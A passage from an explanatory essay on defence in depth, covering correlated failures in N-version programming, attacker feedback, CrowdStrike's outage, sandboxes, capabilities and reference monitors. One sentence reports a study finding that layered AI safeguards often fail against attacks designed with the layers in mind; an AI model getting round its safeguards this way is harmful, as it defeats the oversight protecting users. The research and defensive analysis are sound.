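Software engineers once hoped to multiply reliability in the same way. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. All the versions run at once, and a voter takes the majority answer. The method rests on the belief that people who work separately make different mistakes. In the 1980s, some systems relied on a two-version form of it, including the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310.

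Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that belief statistically. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a simple anti-missile program from the same specification. The program decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another version they had good reason to think correct.

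Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data, calculates that if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

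Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. Four compared angles using their cosines, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees gives a line too. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest, which fits the arithmetic about hard and easy attacks.

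Redundancy still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for three versions voting, roughly a 17-fold improvement. If the failures had been independent, the rates measured for the individual programs would imply a rate of about 0.000001 for three, an improvement of more than 600-fold. An engineer who relied on the product rule would have underestimated the voting system's failure rate by a factor of nearly forty.

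Knight and Leveson drew a narrow conclusion. They had tested one small problem, mostly with programmers who had little professional experience, and they did not claim that N-version programming never works. Algirdas Avizienis, its leading proponent, argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA group had tested 20 programs written by a method close to his team's, and had also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. They found no sign in the published papers that his team had tested that assumption. Their argument was stronger on this point because they had counted failures, while Avizienis offered only a conjecture.

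The result has held up when AI writes the programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with programs that AI coding agents wrote from the original specification. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, the Pascal versions failed together on 426 inputs, compared with 6 expected if failures were independent. The figures were 424 and 6 for Rust, and 424 and 57 for Python. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a broader study by Nogueira and colleagues, covering 224 problems and twelve AI models. In that study, a majority vote among five programs delivered less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

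None of these experiments involved an attacker, and a system that relies on a majority vote differs from a stack in which one working layer is enough. They still bear on security because security products are also programs, often written by people with similar training who are trying to recognise the same attacks. Buying three products from three companies does not make their misses independent, and testing cannot always show whether they are. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need, where a joint failure would be too rare to observe.

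The practical alternative, which Knight and Leveson took from hardware design, is to look for shared causes and design them out. For the clerk's firm, that means listing the administrator accounts, operating systems, update services and suppliers of attack data that each layer depends on. Anything listed under all three layers could account for the 1 per cent.

### Attackers try again

The percentage of cases that a set of layers misses is a better measure of protection against accidents than against attacks. An attacker who finds one document that gets past all the layers can send it to every clerk in the country, so layers that together missed 0.1 per cent of last year's attacks may miss all of this attacker's. A better measure of a layer against such an attacker is how much work it takes to find a way through.

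Three layers of protection can be compared to three dials on a lock, each with 1,000 positions, only one of them correct. An attacker who can test each dial separately needs at most 3,000 tries, 1,000 per dial. If the lock gives no sign until all three dials are right, he may have to try all 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 combinations, or a billion.

| What the attacker can observe | Tries needed, at most | Time at one try a second |
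|---|---|---|
| The result from each layer | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| When he has passed the outer layer, then nothing until he has passed the other two | 1,001,000 | 12 days |
| Only success against all three | 1,000,000,000 | 32 years |

The layers are identical in every row. Whether the work of breaking them adds or multiplies depends on feedback about each layer, which defenders often provide. A login page that rejects a bad password before asking for the second factor confirms every correct guess. A system that takes slightly longer to refuse requests blocked by an inner check reveals how far each request got.

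Nested walls are the worst case, because an attacker who gets through one knows he has succeeded and can work on the next without repeating that work. Once past the firewall, for example, he can see the internal network. The total effort needed to breach nested walls therefore tends to be the sum of the effort for each, even when sales material claims that it multiplies. Effort is more likely to multiply when a single request must pass several checks at once, such as a password and a code verified together.

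Hiding the feedback has limits. A refusal vague enough to frustrate an attacker also leaves an employee who has mistyped her password unsure what to correct. An attacker may also be able to buy the product and practise on his own copy, where he sees everything and sets off no alarms. The billion tries are an upper bound that assumes each layer needs an unrelated trick, and if one trick opens all three, 1,000 tries are enough.

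Layered safeguards on AI models have the same weakness. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) found that safeguards that stopped ordinary attacks often failed against attacks designed with the layers in mind.

Layers that add to the number of tries an attacker needs, rather than multiplying it, are still useful if someone is watching. Suppose each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering an alarm that gets the attacker shut out. He has about a 37 per cent chance of making 1,000 tries unnoticed, but only about a 5 per cent chance of making 3,000. The old military idea of trading ground for time works the same way. This protection is mostly lost if he can make all but the last try on his own equipment, where the defenders can't detect him.

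### When a layer adds risk

Every layer can also break or be taken over by an attacker. Knight and Leveson mention in a footnote that redundancy can make a whole system less reliable, because it adds components. Security software is especially exposed to this problem because it often needs high privileges.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update for Falcon, a program that watches company computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon ran in the Windows *kernel*, the core of the operating system, where it could observe every program and malware could not easily switch it off. Running there also meant that a fault in Falcon could stop the whole machine, not just Falcon. CrowdStrike later explained that the update used 21 input values but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read memory it should not have touched, and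 Windows crashed.

Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed on every restart before they could receive the fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

No attacker was involved. The customers had bought a layer of protection, but installing it in the kernel added it to their trusted base, so one supplier's mistake reached every machine at once. An attacker who controlled the same update service could have done worse, as SolarWinds' customers had already learned from compromised updates to their network monitor. The VPN gateways were also installed as protection, and attackers used them to get in.

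An extra layer brings less benefit as the rest of the system improves, but the risk it adds stays the same. Suppose a firm has a 5 per cent chance of a ruinous breach each year. A new product would stop half of such breaches, but brings a 1 per cent chance of an equally ruinous failure of its own. The total risk would fall from 5 per cent to about 3.5, so the firm should buy it. If the firm's other protections had already cut the chance of a breach to 1 per cent, the same product would raise the total risk to about 1.5 per cent.

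The comparison depends as much on how the firm installs the layer as on what the layer does. A mail filter on a separate machine can fail without stopping the clerk's computer, and it needs no control over her files. Falcon needed deep access, but CrowdStrike did not need to update everyone at once. After the outage, it said it would release such updates in stages. Releasing an update to a small group of machines first limits how many a bad update can reach, much as a bulkhead limits how far a leak can spread.

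### Is layering a good default?

In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (2025), Oscar Delaney, posting as OscarD, says he became suspicious of defence in depth because he only ever heard it praised. He defines it as spreading resources across several independent layers instead of building one that seems very secure, and he acknowledges several advantages. The first improvements to any layer usually take the fewest resources, different threats may need different protections, and even carefully checked code can contain an unknown flaw. A layer that fails to stop an attacker may still delay the attack or alert the defenders.

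Delaney's first objection is that layers can fail together. Alarms, cameras and digital locks that share one power supply all fail when it does. An intelligent adversary can also probe every layer and attack each at its weakest point. Delaney argues that an attacker above some level of skill can get through any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. In his view, no number of consumer-grade products will stop a state with unknown exploits, and one highly secure layer would be better. Small budgets may also achieve more when concentrated on one thing. Adding layers makes the whole system harder to reason about, and the connections between them give attackers more to exploit.

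Suppose a firm can afford either three layers that each take 1,000 tries to break or a single layer that takes 10,000. If the attacker can test the layers separately, the three take only 3,000 tries in total, so the single layer is more than three times as good. If he sees only complete success, the three could take up to a billion tries, which makes them up to 100,000 times as good as the single layer. Delaney's argument is right for the attackers he has in mind, who get feedback or have a trick that works on everything. It is a poor guide to protection against mass automated attacks, where no one is studying the particular victim.

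His recommended alternative also requires a layer that would stop a state attacker, and nobody sells one for most of a firm's software. The few candidates, such as formally verified kernels, cover a narrow part of the system. If a firm relies on a single layer and the proof or test overlooked something, nothing else stops the attack. Delaney concedes both problems when he discusses arguments for AI safety. He would prefer one strong, easily checked case to several fuzzy ones, but admits that such cases are rare and may contain an unforeseen flaw. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) instead starts from the premise that very high safety typically requires several techniques, because no single one guarantees enough.

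In the comments under Delaney's post, Chris Leong supported him with a picture of six children lined up in front of a tank, as an example of layers that should not be called defence in depth. A commenter called zeshen objected that safety engineers want a second barrier because even a very good one sometimes fails, and that both should still be strong. On this view, defence in depth is not a choice between many leaky barriers and one sound one. Delaney answered that limited budgets force a choice between strengthening a few layers and paying for more. Both are right, because zeshen is describing what to build when failure would be catastrophic and money is available, while Delaney is describing how to spend the next pound.

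Another commenter, niplav, wondered whether it is misleading to picture layers as slices of Swiss cheese with holes that rarely line up, because real plans can vary in far more ways than a line through a slice. Niplav then withdrew the attempt as confused, but the worry has some merit, because the picture shows only a straight path through the slices, while an attacker can also go around the layers.

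### Layers and assume breach together

Delaney's choice between one layer and several concerns prevention. A US government standard for contractors combines prevention with the assumption that it will sometimes fail. NIST's Special Publication 800-172, in its 2021 edition, sets enhanced requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' systems. Ee and colleagues class it as defence in depth against *advanced persistent threats*, the trade's term for skilled and well-funded attackers who stay with a target for a long time. Its strategy has three parts:

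- a penetration-resistant architecture, which makes it hard to get in;
- damage-limiting operations, which detect attackers who do get in and restrict what they can do;
- designing for resilience and survivability, so that the organisation can keep working during an attack and recover from it.

NIST uses the term defence in depth for both the castle approach, which is penetration-resistant architecture, and the measures that advocates of ships ask for. On this view, a designer who assumes breach has no reason to give up layers, just as a firm with twenty sealed segments still gains from an outer firewall. Layers and compartments compete for money, but a firm with only one of them depends on it never failing.

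The individual requirements also address both problems with the arithmetic. One is to use a variety of components, so that a single piece of malicious code cannot spread through all of them, which reduces the shared misses. Another is to confuse and mislead adversaries, which makes their feedback less reliable. A third is to have two people approve critical operations, so that one stolen account is not enough to carry them out. But a firm that runs three operating systems for variety has three sets of flaws to patch, and an attacker who needs only a foothold can target whichever system is furthest behind on patches.

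### Impossible, or merely tedious?

In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published a guide for firms that deploy AI agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out steps by itself. *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), the page that introduces the guide, assumes that a breach has already occurred. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a review by a security author, criticises the guide for naming no sources and getting the history of zero trust wrong, but singles out as worth keeping one test for any protection: "Does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?"

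Anthropic had already drawn this distinction in April, in *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026). It lists protections that work through friction, such as rate limits, extra hops between machines, unusual network ports and login codes sent by text message, and expects them to be much less effective against an attacker whose software can grind through tedious steps. It prefers credentials tied to a piece of hardware, access tokens that expire, and having no network path for an attacker to use.

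The test is good at exposing layers that work only if human attackers get bored. For example, moving a service to an unusual port hides it from someone who checks by hand, but a scanner finds it in seconds. However, the line between the two columns is less clear than the question makes it seem.

Rate limits add friction that can make a trivial search impractical. A six-digit code has a million possible values, and software making 1,000 guesses a second can try them all in under 17 minutes. If the login page allows ten guesses an hour per account, the same search takes up to about eleven years. This protects individual users well, but an attacker can get around the limit by spreading guesses across many accounts. With ten guesses an hour on each of 100,000 accounts, he makes a million guesses in an hour and can expect to get into about one account, so the firm as a whole remains poorly protected.

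Some of the recommended barriers are forms of friction too. An access token that expires after an hour forces a thief to steal another one, which is only tedious if he still controls the machine that receives them. Hardware-bound credentials stop him from copying a key and using it elsewhere, but not necessarily from using it on a laptop he has hijacked, like the payroll officer's. Even breaking strong encryption by guessing keys is only tedious in principle, but it counts as impossible because the number of guesses needed is enormous.

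*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* objects that attackers who use AI models have to pay for them and have limited budgets. Abrams (2026), in *Using Microsegmentation to Contain Autonomous AI Agents*, claims that each attempt costs close to nothing, though he works for Akamai, which sells the segmentation he recommends. The disagreement matters less where attackers get feedback on each layer, because 3,000 tries at one cent each cost 30 dollars, which would deter no one. Without that feedback, a billion tries would cost 10 million dollars, and few targets are worth that. Cheap automation therefore does the most harm to layers that an attacker can test separately, and a defender gains more by removing the feedback than by adding another tedious step.

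Having no network path between two machines passes the test most convincingly, but how hard the path is to create depends on why it is missing. If no cable connects the machines, someone has to enter the building to add one. A firewall rule that blocks the connection is only as hard to defeat as the firewall or its administrator's account is to take over, because anyone who controls either can restore the connection with one command.

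## Compartments inside programs: least privilege, sandboxes and capabilities

A firewall can separate two machines but not the parts of one program. A document viewer, for example, contains code for reading fonts, decoding images and running scripts, and a flaw in any of it normally lets an attacker do everything the viewer can do. Developers can limit the damage by splitting the program into compartments and giving each only the access it needs. The operating system then enforces the boundaries between compartments, as a firewall does between network segments.

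### OpenSSH: splitting a login server

Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to computers over a network. Its server needs full control of the machine because it must be able to start a session as any user. It also has to process network data before verifying who sent it. One program originally did both jobs, so a flaw in the code that reads network data could let a stranger take over the machine.

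In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they split OpenSSH into separate *processes*, running programs whose memory the operating system keeps apart. They call this technique *privilege separation*. OpenSSH starts two processes for each connection. The *monitor* keeps full control of the machine but leaves all network traffic to the *child*. Before reading any of that traffic, the child switches to an account that nothing else uses and limits its view of the file system to one empty directory.

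A password login then works like this:

1. The child needs a digital signature to prove the server's identity. It asks the monitor, which sends back the signature but never the private key.
2. The child asks the monitor to look up the account that the visitor named.
3. The child passes on the visitor's password, and the monitor checks it.
4. If the password is right, the child hands over the state of the connection and exits. The monitor starts a new child that has the user's own privileges and no others.

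The monitor keeps a table of the requests it will accept at each stage. Before login, it accepts some of them, including the request for a signature, only once. If the child requests anything else, the monitor shuts down.

Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in the child before logging in. He now controls a process that can't open any of the machine's files. He can ask the monitor to check passwords, but he could have done that from outside. Claiming to have logged in doesn't help him, because the monitor itself decides whether a login has succeeded. If the child had checked passwords and reported the result, the split would have been almost useless.

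Provos and colleagues report that the split confines flaws that had led to full compromise of earlier versions, including some unknown when they built it. They were judging their own design, but later experience supports them. In *SoK*, a 2024 survey of research and practice on dividing programs, Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues cite later OpenSSH flaws that would have let attackers run code, which its compartments confined. They also cite several flaws that let an attacker escape the compartment.

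OpenSSH's developers are still changing how they divide the program. Version 10.0 moved the login code out of the program that handles the rest of the connection and into a separate one, according to OpenSSH's *release 10.0* notes. OpenSSH's *Call for testing* for that version says that the code strangers can reach now shares no memory with the code that runs after login.

### A malicious page in a browser

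A web browser has a harder job, because it runs code from every site its user visits. Most of the risky work happens in the *renderer*, which turns a site's code, fonts and images into the page on the screen. If the clerk opens a page containing a malicious image, a flaw in the image decoder could let the attacker run his own code in the renderer. If the whole browser ran as one process, he would then have access to her saved passwords, other open pages and any file she can open.

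Chrome and other modern browsers run the renderer in a separate process, so the attacker's code cannot read the memory of the main browser process, which holds the passwords. But an ordinary process can still open the user's files, so browsers also filter *system calls*. These are requests from a program to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to another machine. Before the renderer loads a page, the browser gives the operating system a list of the calls the renderer may make. On Linux, it does this with seccomp. When the attacker's code tries to open the clerk's tax return, the operating system blocks the call. The filter also reduces the operating system's own attack surface, because the attacker cannot exploit a flaw in a call his code isn't allowed to make. A compartment that restricts untrusted code in this way is a *sandbox*.

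The attacker can still ask the main process for things that web pages legitimately need, such as the cookies that keep the clerk logged in to a site. Browsers used to put pages from different sites in the same renderer process, so the main process could not distinguish a request for her bank's cookies by the bank's page from one by the attacker's code. With *site isolation*, each renderer process handles pages from only one site, and the main process blocks its access to other sites' private data.

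To get further, the attacker needs a second flaw, which could be in the way the main process handles messages, in a system call that the filter allows, or in the processor. All of these are therefore still in the trusted base. Site isolation also doesn't protect the site where the attack happens, so if the clerk had opened the same image in her webmail, the attacker would have access to her mail.

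OpenSSH divides its code, separating the part that communicates with untrusted clients from the part that has elevated privileges, while site isolation mostly divides data, running multiple copies of the same renderer code so that each sees only one site's data. A browser needs both kinds of division. Lefeuvre and colleagues recommend dividing code when developers distrust a particular piece of it, such as an image library from another supplier, and dividing data when a program serves people who should not see each other's data.

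### The confused deputy

OpenSSH's monitor and the browser's main process both have powers that an attacker lacks, and both act on requests from a component that the attacker may control. Computer scientists call such a program a *deputy*. A *confused deputy* is one that someone has caused to use its own authority for the wrong purpose.

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro tell a simplified version of the classic story. A compiler, which translates source code into something a machine can run, has permission to write to a file called BILL, where it records what each user owes. Users can also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user names BILL. She doesn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler does, so it overwrites the billing records with debugging output.

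Most operating systems control files with *access lists*. Each file has a list of the accounts that may use it, and the operating system checks the list whenever a program tries to open the file. In this story the check works correctly, because the compiler is on BILL's list and the compiler is the program opening the file. But the file's *name* came from the user and the *permission* came from the compiler, and the operating system cannot detect that the two don't belong together.

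The compiler's author could add a check that the user herself is allowed to write to the file she named. But the compiler would then have to know who she is and apply the operating system's rules correctly. Every other program that acts for users would need a similar check, and any program without one would have the same problem.

A *capability* avoids this by combining a resource's name with permission to use it. It is an unforgeable reference that lets whoever holds it use the resource. Instead of sending the compiler a file name, the user would send it a capability to write to her debugging file. She has no capability for BILL, so she cannot direct the debugging output there. The compiler has its own capability for BILL and uses it only for billing.

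Ordinary Unix systems already have something close to this. When a program opens a file, the operating system gives it a *file descriptor*, a handle for using that open file, which the program can pass to another process. OpenSSH uses this to give a logged-in user a terminal. The monitor opens the terminal device, which the child has no permission to do, and passes the child the descriptor. The child can then use that device but still has no general right to open devices.

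A badly written compiler could still write debugging output to the wrong handle, and Miller and colleagues concede that no security model prevents people from writing bad programs. Capabilities also don't help a deputy decide whether a request is sensible. If the clerk is entitled to pay suppliers and an attacker persuades her to pay him, she uses only permissions she legitimately holds.

A recent flaw in OpenSSH shows how a deputy can still misuse its authority when it has to determine where a request came from. OpenSSH's *agent* holds a user's keys and makes signatures for other programs, sometimes including programs on a remote machine. It reserves certain operations for local use, so it has to distinguish remote requests from local ones. According to the notes for OpenSSH's *release 10.5* (2026), a locked agent refused the messages that identified remote connections, so remote machines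 could perform operations reserved for local use. Under a capability design, the remote side would hold a reference that worked only for the permitted operations, and the agent would not have to determine where the request came from.

### Three objections to capabilities

Capabilities are decades old, but most operating systems still use access lists. *Capability Myths Demolished* answers three common arguments that capabilities offer no advantage or have a fatal weakness.

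Miller and colleagues argue that access lists and capabilities are not equivalent, although both seem to record the same table. The table has a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and a mark wherever that user or program may use that resource. An access list is a column of this table and a list of capabilities is a row. Their objection is that the table describes a single moment and leaves out how access changes. An access list also has to name everyone on it in advance, so in practice it names people and not individual running programs. Every program that a clerk starts therefore has all of her access, and a program that only sorts a list of names could delete her files. With capabilities, she could give the program access to the list and nothing else.

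The holder of a capability needs a channel to pass it on, and in most capability systems a channel is itself a capability. If the sorting program has no capability that leads to the internet, directly or through another program, it cannot send the list there. This is the reply to another objection, that capabilities cannot be confined because anyone who holds one can pass it on.

W. E. Boebert made the best-known argument for this objection in 1984. He described a system with a secret level and a public one. A program at the secret level may read public memory but must not write to it, since it could leak secrets that way. An accomplice at the public level has a capability to write to public memory and stores it there. The secret program reads the capability and can now write secrets to public memory. Miller and colleagues accept that this attack works if capabilities are ordinary data that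 a program can copy. But most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so they can let the secret program read public data without letting it obtain capabilities. Miller and colleagues cite a formal proof that systems with separate controls on data and capabilities can enforce confinement.

This is a good answer for capabilities that an operating system manages. It doesn't cover a secret web link that opens a shared document, which is also a kind of capability. Anyone who has the link can email it to someone else, who can then forward it.

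The remaining objection is that nobody can take a capability back. This is strictly true, but the owner can get the same result with a go-between, a method that dates from 1974. Suppose a payroll officer wants to let an auditor read the salary file until Friday. She gives him a capability to a small program that forwards his requests to the file, and keeps a separate capability that switches the forwarder off. After she switches it off on Friday, the auditor still has his capability, but it no longer gives him or anyone he shared it with access to the file. She has to set this up in advance, because she could not put a forwarder in front of a direct capability she had already given him.

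Access lists still have advantages over capabilities. An administrator can find out who can open the salary file by reading its list, whereas in a capability system she might have to trace every path that leads to the file. Lists of named accounts also make it easier to hold somebody responsible after misuse. A firm could reasonably use capabilities to limit what each program can do and named accounts to record who requested each action.

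### Removing access at several scales

Mark Miller, the first author of *Capability Myths Demolished*, later made a broader case with co-authors in *Uphold Voluntarism*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*. The chapter attributes much insecurity to the holes that programmers make in sound boundaries.

It begins with expected risk, which is chance times damage, as in the network calculation. Since nobody knows these numbers for every flaw, Miller and his co-authors use a table as a stand-in. Each row is a *fallible agent*, a person or program that may be malicious or flawed, and each column is a valuable resource. They colour a square red wherever the agent could damage the resource, and treat the total red area as the system's risk.

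Least privilege removes red squares from an agent's row. If the payroll program cannot open the customer database, the square where the two meet turns white. Testing and mathematical proof also reduce the red, by leaving fewer fallible agents with access to each resource. At any one scale, though, most of the red remains, because programs need access to do useful work.

The central idea is to repeat the process inside each square. A firm may decide that its payroll system needs the salary database, and colour that square red. But the payroll system consists of several programs and the database of several tables, and the program that prints payslips does not need the table of bank details. The firm can remove that access, then do the same inside each program.

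The book illustrates the effect with a fractal, made by dividing a red square into nine equal parts, removing one, and repeating the process on each of the remaining eight. Each level leaves 8/9 of the previous area, so the fraction of red left after *n* levels is (8/9)ⁿ, which approaches zero slowly. The book names six scales at which programmers already divide software: functions, classes, modules, processes, machines and services. Six levels would leave 49 per cent of the red, and getting below 10 per cent would take twenty.

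Miller and his co-authors caution that much of the world's software is old and nobody is going to rewrite it. A firm can put an old program in a sandbox that restricts its access to everything outside, but it can't subdivide access within the program, so an attacker who takes over one part can damage everything else in the sandbox.

The size of this effect is easy to work out if one part in nine at every level is old software (an invented share). Each level then removes one part, leaves one solid and divides the other seven further. The solid parts add up to

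1/9 + 7/9² + 7²/9³ + … = (1/9) / (1 − 7/9) = 1/2

so half of the red would remain however many levels the firm added.

| Levels of division | Red left if everything can be divided | Red left if one part in nine stays solid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 89% |
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 6 | 49% | 61% |
| 10 | 31% | 54% |
| 20 | 9% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, going from six levels to ten would reduce the red by only 7 percentage points. A firm in that position would do better to replace the old program that guards its most valuable data.

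The book says that its picture is not to scale and that nobody knows how to measure the quantities. The fraction removed, one part in nine, comes from the fractal, and a real system might remove far more access at one level than at another. Like the network calculation, the picture leaves out differences in value between resources.

The table shows only direct access, which is a more serious problem. The user in the compiler story has no red square for BILL, but she can damage it by misleading a program that has one. *Capability Myths Demolished* criticises the same kind of table for leaving out how authority moves. If the checks between compartments are poor, an attacker can still reach the payroll even after a firm has turned most of the table white.

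### What it costs to divide a program

Few developers divide their programs. Lefeuvre and colleagues examined 1,520 widely installed programs for Debian, a version of Linux, and found that at most 56 had compartments of this kind. Nearly all the deployed examples they studied had only two or three parts, far fewer than a fractal design would have.

Speed is one reason. Whenever one compartment calls another, the machine has to switch between them, and often has to copy and check data too. If each crossing takes a millionth of a second, a program that makes 1,000 crossings a second loses 0.1 per cent of its time, which nobody would notice, but one that makes 100,000 loses 10 per cent. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on where the developers put the boundary. OpenSSH's child makes only a few requests during a login, and Provos and colleagues report no noticeable slowdown. In the 1990s,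 Microsoft put the graphics system of Windows NT in a separate compartment, then reversed the decision in version 4.0 to improve performance.

Separate processes also use more memory. When Google turned on site isolation for almost all desktop users of Chrome in 2018, Google engineer Charlie Reis put the increase at about 10 to 13 per cent in real use. That is a modest increase for keeping the bank's page separate from the attacker's, though it matters more on a cheap phone.

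No good general figure exists for the overhead of dividing a program into compartments. Lefeuvre and colleagues complain that researchers concentrate on how long a switch between compartments takes and neglect other overhead, such as checking the data that passes between them. They also object to comparing a fast mechanism that needs additional software to be safe with a slower one that is safe by itself.

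The labour may be a bigger obstacle. Somebody has to decide what each part needs, write it down as a policy, and update it whenever the program changes. The developers of almost every deployed system in the survey did this by hand. Tools can help, but they can grant too much or too little. A tool that analyses the source code grants everything a part might use, which is usually too much, while one that monitors the program as it runs grants only what the program used during the test. If the program opens an error log only after a disk failure, and no disk failed during the test, the policy will block the log when a disk does fail. OpenSSH's sandbox has broken working systems by being too strict.

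Fully automatic tools also have trouble recognising secrets. They can detect that two parts of a program share data, but not that the data is a private key. Lefeuvre and colleagues conclude that automation saves developers' effort but reduces security. The researchers are more optimistic about old programs than *Gaming the Future* is. Most of the divided programs in their survey, including OpenSSH and Firefox, began as a single piece, so an undivided program can be split if someone has the skill and the time. Firefox was also the only deployed system in the survey whose developers used a tool to help define the boundaries.

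### Flaws in the interfaces between compartments

When developers split an existing program into compartments, calls between parts that were once trusted may now come from an attacker. ImageMagick, a program for converting images, uses a library called Ghostscript to read certain documents. Ghostscript is an obvious candidate for sandboxing because it has a history of serious flaws. But ImageMagick gives Ghostscript a function for delivering text. Ghostscript supplies the text, its length and the address where it should go, and ImageMagick copies the text there without adequate checks. An attacker who hijacked Ghostscript could use this function at any time to overwrite memory outside the sandbox, even if the sandbox itself had no flaw.

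Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, studied how common such flaws are in 25 popular programs, at 39 boundaries where a developer might sensibly divide them. Their tool, ConfFuzz, simulated an attacker who had taken over one side of each boundary. It repeatedly altered the data crossing to the other side and recorded what crashed. After removing duplicates, they had 629 flaws. Only three of the 39 boundaries had none. At more than three quarters of the boundaries, the attacker could make the other side write to memory it should not have touched.

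A small interface was no safer than a large one. The second-worst result came from the interface between the Apache web server and its add-on modules, which consisted of a single function but had 71 flaws. Each time Apache calls a module through that function, it passes a record with more than 75 fields, many of which point to other parts of the server's internal state. A tighter boundary, around the text-formatting library that the module used, had less than a fifth as many flaws. The library did the same work but had no access to Apache's internals.

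Boundaries intended to protect secrets did badly too. Several research projects have tried to keep the keys of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in a separate compartment. The rest of the program requests encryption by passing the compartment the memory locations of the data and the key. In another case of the confused deputy, an attacker can pass the location of the secret key as the data and the location of a key he already knows as the key. The compartment then encrypts its own secret key, and the attacker decrypts the result. Lefeuvre and colleagues propose that the compartment record where its keys are and reject any request to treat them as data. A capability that allowed the caller to encrypt with a key but not to read it would work in much the same way.

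These results don't mean that 36 out of 39 divided programs are insecure. Nobody had designed most of these interfaces to withstand an attack from within. A crash in a test is not always a flaw that an attacker can use, and the attacker would need to have taken over one side of the interface already. The tests probably also missed flaws, because they exercised only a fraction of many interfaces and ConfFuzz did not check for leaks of secret data. Programs that were deliberately split can have the same weakness. ConfFuzz found a flaw about ten years old, though one that would have been hard to exploit, in Nginx, a web server whose developers had separated a powerful master process from its workers.

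Lefeuvre and colleagues, in their later survey, predict that if compartments become common, "interface safety flaws will be the main vulnerabilities of tomorrow." This seems likely, because attackers who get into a compartment will look for a way out. Compartments still improve security if attackers need one flaw to get in and another to get out. But the second flaw may be easy to find if developers have split an old program into compartments without changing the calls between them.

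The three boundaries without flaws all passed data in only one direction, which suggests designing others the same way. One program, for example, sent messages to a logging library and used nothing that came back, so a hijacked library could not mislead it. Most compartments have to return something, though, and fixing them often means redesigning the interface so that each side manages its own memory and passes as little as possible.

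Developers can also check data before doing anything complicated with it. In August 2026, OpenSSH changed its server to check whether it accepts a visitor's type of key before running the code that interprets the rest of the key, so strangers can no longer reach some of that code. An engineer at Anthropic suggested the change. OpenSSH's developers had been receiving many reports of flaws found with the help of AI models, and in a number of cases a second researcher had independently found the same flaw. They took this as a sign that attackers could find such flaws too, and began releasing fixes more often.

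## The trusted base: making what everything relies on small and correct

The compartments in OpenSSH and in browsers hold only as long as the operating system keeps one process out of another's memory. Researchers have worked for half a century on what an operating system's kernel must be like before anyone can safely rely on it.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its existing method was to guard the machine and the lines into it, and to clear every user for the most secret file on it. As Anderson (1972) explained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, this perimeter removes the threat from insiders only by definition. Once people without clearance can run their own programs on the machine, a potential attacker is already inside, so whatever controls those programs has to provide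 the defence.

The panel proposed a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether the user behind it has permission. The panel set three requirements for the hardware and software that do this:

1. Every access goes through the check. If some programs may skip it, they are part of the security machinery too and have to meet the other requirements.
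2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates the third requirement with being able to prove the mechanism correct.

Anderson's example of a failure was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that restriction switched off, which left many accesses unchecked. If the operating system itself counts as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and people hired to break into it had repeatedly succeeded.

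The requirements are just as useful for judging newer designs. Zero trust's policy enforcement point is a reference monitor for a network. It meets the first requirement only if every route to the application passes through it, and a gateway with a lot of unexamined code does not meet the third.

The panel also made clear that a reference monitor depends on something else identifying the user correctly, on the hardware working and on nobody having physical access to the machine. Even a perfect monitor would let in an attacker using the payroll officer's session.

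### The Orange Book and economy of mechanism

The Orange Book, which the US Department of Defense (1985) first issued in 1983 and revised two years later, graded computer systems partly on these requirements. The grades ran from D, for systems that met no higher standard, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. At B3, a system had to satisfy the reference monitor requirements and leave out code it did not need to enforce its security policy. A1 required the same functions, but developers also had to specify the design formally and verify it. Honeywell's SCOMP was one of the few systems to reach A1.

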